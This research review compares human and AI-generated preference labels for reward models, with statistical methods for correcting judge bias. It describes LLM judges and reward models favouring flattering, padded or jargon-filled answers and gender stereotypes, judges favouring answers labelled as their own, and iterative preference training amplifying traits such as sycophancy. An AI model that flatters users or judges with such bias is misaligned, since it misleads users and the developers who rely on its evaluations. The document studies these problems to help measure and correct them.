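| Task | The two people agreed | Judge agreed with one person | Judge agreed with the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80% | 72% | 76% |
| Summaries | 60% | 78% | 66% |

With 50 items, a figure of 76% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. On summaries, the two people agreed little more often than they would have by chance, so their choices are a weak standard for evaluating the judge. The judge may well be adequate for showing that $200 of generated data helps a lot. It is less suited to showing whether human data overtakes generated data by a few points, because one of the policies was trained on a model's labels and another model scored both.

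### The earlier comparison of human and AI feedback

The best-known experiment on this question is Lee and colleagues' comparison of RLAIF and RLHF from 2023–24. They used the same pairs for both kinds of label, tested the reward models on held-out human choices, and then had people judge the policies. Most later experiments lack the advantage of this design, though the model Lee and colleagues used, PaLM 2, is long out of date. Banerjee and colleagues criticise the experiment for using equal numbers of human and AI labels and ignoring the difference in cost, but if anything that choice favoured the human labels.

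The last two columns of the table show how often raters preferred the trained policy to the model it started from, except in the bottom row, where they show the share of answers that raters considered harmless.

| Task | Reward model accuracy, human labels | Reward model accuracy, AI labels | Policy, human labels | Policy, AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 73% | 71% |
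| Helpful dialogue | 76.0% | 67.8% | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue | 72.1% | 69.7% | 76% | 88% |

The reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, by between 2.4 and 8.2 percentage points. But people liked the resulting policies equally on two tasks, and on the third they rated the AI-trained policy as harmless more often. When raters compared the two policies' summaries directly, they preferred each half the time.

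Some of the extra accuracy from human labels may have come from learning the habits of that dataset's annotators. This would help predict more labels from the same people, but not produce answers that new raters prefer. Cui and colleagues' results with UltraFeedback are consistent with this, since human labels helped mainly on the datasets they came from. A reward model can also rank many close pairs incorrectly and still steer a policy away from bad answers.

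Summary length may partly explain the similar results. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the original model, and raters tend to like longer summaries. After a statistical correction for length, the win rates on summaries fell from 71% to 59% for AI labels and from 73% to 61% for human labels. In both cases, more than half of the margin above 50% disappeared.

Better labels didn't reliably produce more accurate reward models. When PaLM 2 reasoned before judging summaries, its labels agreed with people 78.0% of the time, compared with 76.1% for a plain prompt. But the reward model trained on the reasoned labels predicted 74.2% of held-out choices, while the one trained on the plain labels predicted 77.9%. People still preferred the policy trained with the reasoned labels. Lee and colleagues conclude that the only sure test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and have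 people judge the results. That is the right test for a developer who wants a good policy, but it doesn't measure how well the reward model predicts people's choices.

Results for policies also depend on the training method. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) replaced the original labels in Anthropic's dataset with labels from a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. In a small human evaluation, a policy trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of the time against one trained on 50,000 original labels when both were trained with IPO. With direct preference optimisation, the probe's labels did worse than the originals. A developer who had tried only one of these methods would therefore have reached the wrong general conclusion about the probe's labels.

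Lee and colleagues also tried adding AI labels to the human ones for summaries and found no improvement. Three separate studies have now tried simple mixtures, and none beat the better source alone. Only the weighted mixture did. Lee and colleagues limit their own conclusion, writing that the standard in medicine, law and employment should still be human experts who carefully apply strict policies.

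In a 2026 review of this line of work, Liu and colleagues accept that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. They warn that a judge's bias, its overconfidence, or answers unlike those it handles well can still distort what a policy learns. These problems can go unnoticed if the test covers only summaries and everyday conversation.

### Moral and social questions

A reward model's accuracy on summaries and coding questions is weak evidence of whether it has learned people's moral views. *Misaligned by Reward* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested this more directly by turning existing datasets on morality, safety and stereotypes into pairs of answers. The first version of the paper tested older models and concluded that reward models often prefer socially undesirable answers. The current version, retitled *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, covers 27 models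 and finds a more uneven pattern.

It looks closely at five leading reward models, most of which learned at least partly from generated comparisons. Skywork's small model was trained on a cleaned version of the mostly machine-labelled dataset that was also used to train the gold model in the LENS experiments. INF-ORM-70B was trained on the same pairs, along with GPT-4o's estimates of how much better each preferred answer was. Eurus-RM-7B used UltraFeedback among other sources, and InternLM2-7B used 2.4 million comparisons, some from people and some from models.

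These models did well on simple moral norms. In one story, Jerry is late for work and can't find his toothbrush. He either buys a new one on the way or uses his partner's. In the second case, his partner finds out and ends the relationship. The prompt leaves out the norm that people should use only their own toothbrush. Across 1,000 such stories, the five models scored the acceptable action higher 88% to 95% of the time. They also scored safe answers above unsafe ones in 84% to 92% of pairs, although that test set is itself synthetic.

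Reward models' scores on everyday moral judgments depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez first presented each short description of an act as a reply to the question of whether the action was morally acceptable. The five models ranked the acceptable act higher in 39% to 89% of properly matched pairs. When the prompt instead asked for a description of an acceptable act, all five scored at least 95%. A low score on a moral test may therefore mean only that the format is unlike the conversations a reward model was trained on. Long Reddit posts remained difficult with either prompt. Even with the better one, the models ranked a random acceptable post above a random unacceptable one only 58% to 66% of the time.

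The results on stereotypes were less reassuring. Each pair contained a stereotypical continuation of a sentence and one that went against the stereotype. The five models favoured the stereotype in 52% to 67% of the gender pairs, but favoured the opposite in 54% to 67% of the religion pairs, of which there were only 78. Skywork's model looked almost perfectly neutral overall because its leanings on gender and occupation cancelled out its opposite leanings on race and religion. Of 16 dedicated reward models in the wider group, 12 clearly preferred gender stereotypes and none clearly preferred the reverse.

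A model can also avoid stereotypes in an unhelpful way. OffsetBias-8B, trained on data meant to remove biases, preferred an irrelevant sentence to a relevant but stereotypical one in 69% of pairs. For example, the irrelevant option after "My professor is a Hispanic man" is "The knee was bruised". InternLM2-7B did the same in 56% of pairs, but this preference disappeared when the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation of the text.

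How useful these tests are as evidence about human choices depends on where their labels came from. For stereotypes, Ghazaryan and Dönmez decided that the answer against the stereotype should win, without asking a sample of users which sentence they preferred. If annotators tend to favour gender stereotypes, a reward model that does the same may predict their choices accurately, even though it would be a poor guide to the values people endorse.

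The tests can't show that generated labels caused the biases either, because they included no matching set of models trained only on human labels. The base models may also have caused them. Differences on race and religion mostly followed the base model family, in line with what Christian and colleagues found about values inherited from pretraining. Elle's earlier study comparing reward models with opinion surveys also found that reward models can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that steering them was not enough to correct this.

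### Where generated labels are good enough

Generated labels are good enough for a task if a reward model trained on them predicts new human choices about as well as one trained on human labels. Results differ a great deal between tasks. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, switching to AI labels lowered the reward model's accuracy by 2.4 points on harmlessness and 8.2 points on helpfulness. Harmlessness may be easier because people broadly agree about which requests are dangerous and have written a lot about the subject, whereas helpfulness depends more on what a particular person wanted.

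A judge model can apply a person's preferences very reliably when they are written down. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct a list of what a particular user wanted from an answer and compared its choices with those of human raters who used the same criteria. They agreed on the better answer in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs and contradicted each other in only nine. Nearly all the rest were pairs that the judge scored as ties. But the pairs were easy. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave the better answers an average of 0.97 and the worse ones 0.12. The list also told the judge what the user valued, so the judge did not have to infer it.

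Human choices also seem easier to predict in mathematics, where answers can be checked. *DualEval* (2026) measured how often two reward models, one public and one proprietary, picked the answer that people had chosen. The public model did so for 71% of mathematics pairs, 60% of general pairs and 57% of coding pairs, and the proprietary model for 88%, 74% and 74%. People comparing two mathematics solutions can often look for the correct one, which gives a reward model something definite to predict. Coding answers can also be checked, but choices between them were no easier to predict than those in general conversation, perhaps because users also care about how the code is written and explained. The results don't separate the effect of generated labels from other differences between the models.

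Even within a task, some generated labels are more reliable than others. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used language models to compare corrections of ungrammatical sentences. It kept pairs on which three judgments were unanimous and discarded those that split two to one. Four people then checked 50 pairs of each kind. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched the models' label on 77.4% of the unanimous pairs and 57.9% of the split ones. With so few pairs, the difference could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect. However, keeping only unanimous labels removes the close calls from which a reward model could learn how evenly people are divided.

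Unanimous judgments can also share a bias. When one option was a full rewrite of the sentence, people preferred the rewrite in 83.3% of cases on which they agreed, but the models did so in only 66.7%. A developer who checked only the models' consistency would not have noticed this difference.

Privacy is a clear case where language models without special training aren't enough to predict human choices. Whether an assistant should mention someone's illness in an email depends on who will read it, what they already know and what the sick person would want. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), such models predicted which answer people preferred in only 43% to 52% of 200 test comparisons, which the paper describes as near chance. Training on human annotations raised accuracy by 29 to 34 points, and the best model reached 83%.

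Using an untrained model's judgments as the reward left the policy worse than when it started. A more capable judge might do better, since the most accurate of the trained reward models had only 4 billion parameters. But the same untrained model became the strongest source of reward in the study when its prompt included people's annotations for the case in question, so it could apply human judgments that it could not infer on its own.

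## When does generated data drift towards the generator's biases?

A judge that disagrees with people on 20% of pairs can produce a badly skewed reward model if its mistakes follow a pattern, while one that disagrees on 30% can still produce a sound model if its mistakes are unrelated to each other.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors, like Wu's swapped labels, shrink a preference without reversing it, as long as they affect fewer than half the labels. If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B and a generator randomly gets 20% of labels wrong, 62% of its labels will favour A.

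Now suppose that A is a padded version of B and only 38% of people prefer it, but the generator favours padding. A simple way to model this is to add a fixed bonus b to the log odds, where g is the share of people who prefer A and g̃ is the generator's probability of picking it:

$$\log\frac{\tilde g}{1-\tilde g} = \log\frac{g}{1-g} + b$$

People's log odds are log(0.38/0.62) ≈ −0.49. A bonus of 1 raises this to 0.51, which corresponds to 62%. Both generators therefore choose A 62% of the time, although in the second case most people prefer B. Collecting more labels doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the observed share settles on 62% in both.

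A bonus of 1 overturns any preference for the plainer answer that fewer than 73% of people share, while a bonus of 0.2 overturns only those that fewer than 55% share. Small biases therefore change the order mainly when people are almost evenly split.

Experiments confirm that reward models tolerate a good deal of random error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that a reward model trained with a quarter of its labels randomly corrupted still scored 80.4% on RewardBench, close to its score with clean labels. With entirely random labels it scored 53.2%, about chance. A uniform shift in the ratings also did almost no harm. Such a shift is systematic, but it doesn't depend on what the answers contain, so the reward model has no feature to associate it with.

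Real errors are less uniform than random flips. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. This alone needn't cause drift, because each pair keeps its correct order as long as its own error rate stays below one half. But some tasks lose more signal than others. In the *Beyond Binary Preferences* experiments, accuracy on safety questions held up under heavy noise, while accuracy on difficult chat and reasoning questions fell more.

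Human annotators can also make systematic errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that annotators' state while they work can shift their choices in one direction on certain kinds of prompt, and that annotators who share working conditions may share the shift. A reward model would learn that shift just as it would learn a judge's.

Drift is most likely when the generator's errors correlate with a feature that the reward model can learn, that feature is common in the answers, and the generator is weak or strongly biased in the domain. The drift may grow if the generator's outputs are then used as training data.

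### Length, lists and flattery

Style is probably the easiest kind of feature for a reward model to learn. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove it, so that both versions in a pair were the model's rewrites. In the jargon version of an answer about exercise, for example, maintaining healthy blood pressure became "hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models and three commercial language models of the time chose between the versions in 100 pairs per feature, and three people judged each pair.

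On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Disagreement varied a lot by feature and was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than half the pairs. The reward models picked the structured version 89.5% of the time, but people liked structure about as much, so a reward model that favours lists may simply be predicting people's choices well.

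The reward models picked the flattering answer about as often as people did (about 50% of the time), though they disagreed with people on 40.6% of individual pairs. The judges picked it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. If a judge picks the flattering answer 80% of the time where people are evenly split, its bonus for flattery is log 4 ≈ 1.39 in log-odds. In a training set, a bonus of that size would overturn a preference for the plain answer shared by up to 80% of people.

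Tests on near-identical pairs can make a small bias look large, though. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, the label favoured that answer 54.4% of the time. If nothing else separated the answers, a well-trained reward model would give jargon a bonus of log(0.544/0.456) ≈ 0.18. Because a reward model gives the same scores every time, even this small bonus would make it pick the jargon version in every pair that differed in no other way. A majority of three people with the same 54.4% leaning would pick it only 57% of the time, so the test would show a gap of 43 points even though the reward model had learned the leaning exactly. This can't explain the whole result, because on average people slightly disfavoured the five features, while the reward models favoured them.

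Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute these biases to human choices in the training data, where the label favoured a structured answer over an unstructured one 65.5% of the time. But the data came from a later version of the Skywork collection, and models had supplied most of the labels in the original version. The 65.5% is therefore better evidence that generated labels favour lists than that people do. Human data does share some of these biases. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study liked lists, and the raters in Lee and colleagues' experiment liked longer summaries. But Bharadwaj and colleagues' study included no reward model trained only on human labels, so we don't know whether those labels alone would have led reward models to favour jargon and vagueness.

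The researchers also tried to remove the biases through further training. They had GPT-4o add the unwanted feature to rejected answers, then trained the reward models on pairs in which these altered answers were still rejected. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements on vagueness and jargon. However, disagreement on structure rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because people had liked the lists that the new data penalised. Generating data by a rule that a feature is always bad also introduces a systematic bias.

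Models and people can apply the same idea, such as verbosity, very differently. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), model judges' ratings of how verbose an answer was correlated with its raw length at 0.87, while people's ratings correlated at 0.44. Length therefore explains about three quarters of the variation in the judges' ratings but only a fifth in people's. People may not call a long answer verbose if it contains a lot of information. According to the paper, combining several judges reduces their individual quirks but not the biases they share.

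An older experiment gives some idea of how often models disagree with the same human labels. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, examined a reward model trained partly on Anthropic's crowdworker comparisons. Even after this training, it scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of those comparisons. The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo assess the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with it both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model had disagreed both times. The two models may share a bias, or both may be right about labels that the crowdworkers got wrong. Revel and colleagues found that ambiguous pairs were partly responsible for the disagreement.

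### How common does the feature have to be?

A bonus for lists affects a comparison only when one answer is a list and the other isn't. Otherwise it cancels out. If half of all answers are lists and a developer pairs them at random, the reward model can learn about lists from half the comparisons. If 90% of answers are lists, it can learn about them from only 18% of comparisons, and if 1% are, from only 2%. A reward model therefore learns most easily about features that are common but far from universal.

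Even a rare kind of comparison can appear many times in a large dataset. Two per cent of 100,000 comparisons is 2,000 pairs, enough to measure a 62–38 leaning to within about one percentage point. Generated labels are cheap, so a developer can easily collect enough of them for a reward model to learn a generator's unusual leanings as well as its common ones.

A reward model can also use the identity of the model that wrote an answer as a feature. Melikidze and colleagues paired a large Qwen model's answers with a small one's, so the writer differed in every comparison, and the resulting reward model was poor. *RewardBench 2* provides a milder example involving Tulu, a family of open models. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data, which includes answers written by a Tulu model, scored Tulu's answers higher than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

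### Do judges favour their own answers?

Several studies have found that language models choose their own answers more often than they should when judging. If that is right, a reward model trained on a judge's labels would learn to reward that judge's writing style. Recent work has made this much less certain.

The usual test for self-preference gives a judge its own wrong answer and another model's right one, and counts a vote for the wrong answer as self-preference. But the judge has already failed on this question, so it may be unable to tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with a third model's wrong answer in place of the judge's. They counted as self-preference only the votes the judge gave its own wrong answer beyond those it gave the third model's.

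Across 37,448 comparisons based on the methods of four earlier studies, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference also appeared when the judge's own answer was absent. Correcting for this removed nearly all of the self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but less of it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers 62% of its vote on average, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 65% and 23 points. These estimates rest on only 50 and 58 questions, but larger models tended to show more of the bias on other tests too. Having the judge reason before voting did not reliably reduce the bias.

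The 89.6% is less reassuring for reward models than it sounds, because the control separates self-preference from other errors without showing that those other errors are random. If an unsure judge picks more or less at random, its labels only shrink the margins. If it relies on length or a confident tone, its errors are systematic, but the control subtracts them because they affect both wrong answers equally. The control also subtracts the error when several models repeat the same myth and the judge accepts it from all of them. A reward model trained on the labels would still learn these systematic errors. In many of the tests, the judges gave their own wrong answers 30% to 50% of the vote, which suggests uncertainty more than conviction. A weak judge therefore seems to add a lot of random error and an unknown amount of systematic error.

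Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two other models had judged roughly equal in quality. Twenty models each judged pairs that included one of their own answers, seeing every pair in both orders. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs. Its baseline, the rate at which it picked a given answer both times when judging other models' answers, was 43%, so its self-preference score was +0.31. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer both times in 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%, for a score of −0.23. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three were close to neutral.

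The baseline fails to remove general preferences for a style, as it is meant to, because it counts each pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target. It should therefore always come to about half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. A judge that always picked the longer answer, and always wrote the longest one itself, would score +0.5 without recognising its own work.

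It hardly matters to a developer whether the cause is length or self-recognition, because the reward model would learn to favour the judge's kind of answer either way. The negative scores are more informative, because labels from Claude Sonnet 4.5 would tend to push a reward model away from Claude's own way of writing. A reward model can therefore drift towards a generator's biases without coming to favour answers that resemble the generator's.

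In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style from the test by having ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. Each model did this 30 times, and a simple classifier could identify the model from its choices about half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

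The models then rated all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told who had made them. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, but most of the other judges rated them highly too. After adjusting for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.003 points. This excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same scores, and including them raises the average to 0.18.

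Authorship labels had a much clearer effect. Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher when the prompt called it their "own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The true author made no significant difference. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own, and six of them both raised the scores of those selections and lowered the scores of the others. In a second experiment, where judges rated research proposals out of 10, the same labels raised overall scores by 0.20 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

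This bias is easy to avoid because the prompt doesn't need to include who wrote each answer. It would also cancel out if the prompt described both answers in a pair as the judge's own. The risk is greatest when the prompt identifies only one of the two as the judge's own, for example when a model compares its revision of its own draft with an answer from elsewhere.

### Values inherited from the base model

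Some of a reward model's biases don't come from its labels. When Wu swapped half the labels, so that they carried no information, the model's scores still tended to rise with length. The correlation was 0.39, compared with 0.16 for clean labels.

Every reward model starts with the weights of a base model, and Christian and colleagues studied what those weights contribute. They ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every entry in its vocabulary as an answer. In earlier work, a reward model based on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", while one based on Meta's Llama gave them to variations of "Freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same comparisons.

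To test whether this held more generally, the researchers gave ten leading reward models 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They compared the scores for 263 words that psychologists associate with agency (achieving one's own goals) or communion (forming and keeping relationships). For the "best thing" questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words such as "love" and "friends" lower. For the "worst thing" questions, the pattern reversed.

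The difference between Gemma-based and Llama-based models was moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and both families averaged more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring entries. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. For positive questions, Llama-based models also ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher.

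The same split was already present in the base models. Before any reward training, Llama 3.2 3B gave relatively higher probabilities to agency words and Gemma 2 2B to communion words. This was true both of the versions tuned to follow instructions and of the original pretrained ones. The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn one model into the other. Rearranging the formula for the ideal policy gives

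$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{Llama}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{Gemma}}(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The weighting keeps words that neither model would use from dominating. Of the 85,517 vocabulary entries that the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest reward and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

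In their main experiment, Christian and colleagues tested whether training removes the difference by training reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed at first but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training. With a different dataset, they varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data narrowed the gap, which closed at roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset had little effect.

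Training on preference data did not always remove the differences between model families. Reward models based on Qwen leaned towards communion even more than those based on Gemma, and still differed from the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed widely after more than 630,000. That group's training method deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, so it may also preserve more of the base model's values.

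Reward models normally score much longer answers than the one-word answers in the study, which didn't measure how often these leanings change the choice between two full answers. *RewardBench 2* provides some evidence about full answers. It found that reward models favour answers from their own base model or its relatives slightly more than reward models built on other bases do. The effect remained when the models were separated by training data.

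Inheritance doesn't depend on who labelled the comparisons. A reward model trained on human choices starts from the same weights, so it can keep the same leanings. The problem may even be worse with human data, because it costs more and there is usually less of it. Generated labels could wear down the base model's leanings more cheaply, but they might put the judge's in their place. If the judge and the base model come from the same family, the labels may do little to correct leanings that the two share. (A judge can also favour models trained on its own outputs, a problem known as preference leakage.)

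A fair comparison of human and generated labels therefore has to use the same base model for both. Driss and colleagues trained two copies of one small Qwen model. Had they trained Llama on the human labels and Gemma on the generated ones, any difference in the values the two reward models favoured could have come from the starting weights. With a shared base model, both reward models still inherit the same tendencies from it, so repeating the comparison with a second base model would show whether the result depends on the first.

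### What happens over repeated rounds?

When a model's outputs become training data for its successor, a small bias might grow with each generation. Suppose a reward gives flattering answers a bonus of 0.5, β is 1, and the policy initially flatters users half the time. After one round of ideal training, it flatters them 62% of the time. If each new round starts from the latest policy and penalizes divergence from that policy, the share rises to 73% after two rounds, 88% after four and 98% after eight. If every round restarts from the original policy with the same reward, the share stays at 62%.

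The experiments in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) fit this pattern fairly well. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues gave open models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, superstitious optimism and a gushing mystical style they call "bliss". They then trained each new model on the previous one's outputs.

In the first set of experiments, each new model started from the original weights and learned to imitate its predecessor's outputs. The traits mostly persisted or faded. With free-standing documents, only 12 of 270 runs showed amplification, which the researchers define as a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. With chat replies, amplification was also rare, and it usually disappeared when those cases were rerun with new random seeds. Amplification also often ruined the text, as when a model with a superstitious trait ended up producing little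 but lucky emojis.

Preference training, by contrast, used direct preference optimisation, with the latest model's answers preferred and the original model's answers rejected. When each round continued from the previous weights, the traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. The text stayed fairly coherent, though the sentences became much shorter. When each round restarted from the original weights, the growth mostly vanished. The exception was training with a large dataset and a constant learning rate, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

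In this design every label favours the newer model's answer, whatever it contains, so training systematically rewards anything that distinguishes the newer model. Roe and colleagues intend it as a simplified model of users who consistently prefer the latest version of a chatbot. It shows what a constant bias can do, but not how strong the biases in real preference data are. The experiments also used small datasets, only 12 test questions per trait, scored by GPT-4o-mini, and no separate reward model. The researchers recommend limiting the number of preference-training rounds that build on one another, and watching for traits that people tend to rate highly but developers don't want, such as exaggerated positivity.

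Self-rewarding training usually takes the riskier form, in which each round starts from the model produced by the previous round. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes the hope that the model's judging will improve along with its answers, as it did for Yuan and colleagues. But any bias that affects both its writing and its judging also carries over to the next round.

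*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that the effect of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, which seems somewhat reassuring. In the proof, a poor model is one that spreads its probability over many answers. The paper measures this spread with a condition number, the average across prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A value of 1 means the model always gives the same answer to a given prompt.

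In the earlier example, where a 60–40 split between two answers became 96–4 after three rounds, the condition number falls from 1.67 to 1.04. By the theory's standard the model has improved, and on a mathematics problem it may well have. But the reward is the model's own log-probability, so the process never compares the answers with what people want. Each ideal update also keeps the answers in the same order of probability, so the answer that was most probable at the start remains so, even if its initial lead came from a bias in the base model.

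## Can a small set of human labels correct a large generated set?

A developer who has both a judge's label and a person's label for a few hundred pairs can measure the judge's error and subtract it from results on a much larger set that only the judge has labelled. Survey statisticians have long used this idea, and several groups have recently adapted it to preference data.

The human labels are essential. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons contain no information about how much of its preference for, say, longer answers reflects quality and how much is bias. A statistical method that separates the two using only the judge's labels depends on an assumption its designer made. Having the judge compare the same content in different presentations rules out quality as an explanation for its choice, but this reveals only which presentation the judge prefers.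 Human labels are still needed to establish whether people share that preference.

### Subtracting the judge's error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the general method. To estimate how often people prefer the longer answer, they would take the judge's average over the large set and subtract its average error on the doubly labelled pairs:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat z_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\hat z_j - z_j\right)$$

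Here ẑ is the judge's label (1 for the longer answer, 0 for the shorter one) and z is the person's. The large set has N pairs, and n pairs have both labels.

Suppose the judge prefers the longer answer in 70% of the large set. On 500 pairs that people also labelled, the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time and people pick it 55%. The judge's rate is 17 points too high, so the corrected estimate for the large set is 70 − 17 = 53%.

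Writing the same sum as 55 + (70 − 72) = 53 makes it easier to see what the generated labels contribute. The estimate starts from the people's 55%. The judge's labels suggest that longer answers happen to be preferred slightly more often in the 500 pairs than in the large set, so the estimate moves down by 2 points. The judge's bias affects both the 70 and the 72, so it cancels out.

The 95% margin of error is

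$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat z - z)}{n} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat z)}{N}}$$

With a very large generated set, the second term almost disappears. The variance in the first term is the rate at which the judge and people disagree, minus the square of the average error. If they disagree on 30% of pairs, the variance is 0.30 − 0.17² ≈ 0.27, and the margin is about ±4.6 points. The 500 human labels alone would give ±4.4, so adding a million generated labels would make the estimate slightly less precise. If they disagree on only 18% of pairs, the margin falls to about ±3.4. Getting that margin from human labels alone would take about 820 of them.

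The judge's average error is 17 points at both 18% and 30% disagreement. At 18%, nearly all the errors favour the longer answer, but at 30%, many also favour the shorter one. A consistent bias is easy to measure and subtract, but scattered errors make the measurement noisy. In ordinary training, by contrast, consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) multiplies the predictions' contribution by a number λ, chosen from the data, so that unreliable predictions count less. Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and 1 gives the full correction. In the example, the best λ is about 0.44 at 30% disagreement and 0.74 at 18%.

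| Judge and people disagree on | 500 human labels alone | Full correction | Tuned correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of pairs | ±4.4 | ±4.6 | ±4.0 |
| 18% of pairs | ±4.4 | ±3.4 | ±3.2 |

Real judges can be at the unhelpful end of this range. In Driss and colleagues' data, Gemini disagreed with Arena users on 31.9% of pairs. Some of that disagreement would remain with any judge, because people also disagree with one another. The correction therefore saves fewer human labels the more people disagree. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested the correction on six scientific problems, such as estimating the share of galaxies with spiral arms. It reduced the number of trusted labels needed to reach a conclusion by 15% to 60%.

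The method also requires that the doubly labelled pairs be a random sample of the large set, and that the judge has not learned from their human labels. If a developer chooses the judge's prompt by its agreement with the same 500 pairs, the judge's errors will look smaller on those pairs than on the rest of the set. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a version for researchers who have to train the predictor on the small labelled set. It gives more precise results than setting aside part of that set for training.

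### From an average to a training loss

A developer can correct a training loss in the same way. Xia and colleagues call their method debiased direct preference optimisation (DDPO). It trains a policy directly, but the formula works equally well for a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell(i,\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[\ell(j,\hat z_j) - \ell(j,z_j)\big]$$

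Here ℓ is the loss on one comparison with a given label, and the weight w is 1 when both sets contain the same kinds of answers. If the sampling conditions hold, the corrected loss equals, on average, the loss that human labels for the whole large set would have given, however biased the judge is. It corrects for length, lists and any other feature the model can represent, without anyone naming them. This correction can reverse the effect of a wrong label, whereas Driss and colleagues' weighting can only reduce it.

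With the Bradley–Terry loss, the bracket is zero when the judge and the person agree. When they disagree, it equals the score of the person's choice minus the score of the judge's choice. Training therefore pushes those two scores apart equally strongly however wide the gap becomes, whereas in ordinary training the push fades once the model ranks a pair correctly. A model flexible enough to memorise individual pairs could keep lowering the corrected loss forever by widening these gaps. The theory behind DDPO excludes this by assuming rewards are bounded, but in practice a developer would have to stop training early or penalise extreme scores.

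The weights matter when the human-labelled answers, perhaps written by an older model, differ in kind from those in the large set. An answer's weight is its probability under the model that wrote the large set, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labelled set. A pair's weight is the product of its two answers' weights. Suppose 60% of answers in the large set are lists, compared with 30% in the human-labelled set. A pair of lists then has a weight of (0.6/0.3)² = 4, a pair without lists has a weight of about 0.33, and a mixed pair has a weight of about 1.14. Weighting gives the 500 pairs the same share of lists as the large set, but a few pairs count so heavily that the 500 are only about as informative as 245 equally weighted pairs.

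Weights can become much more extreme for whole answers than for this two-way split. If one model gives every word in a pair of 200-word answers 1% more probability than the other model does, the pair's weight is 1.01⁴⁰⁰, or about 54. Developers can cap extreme weights, but this brings back some of the bias. The weights also adjust only for different answers to the same prompts, not for different prompts. And weighting can't make up for kinds of answers that are missing from the human-labelled set.

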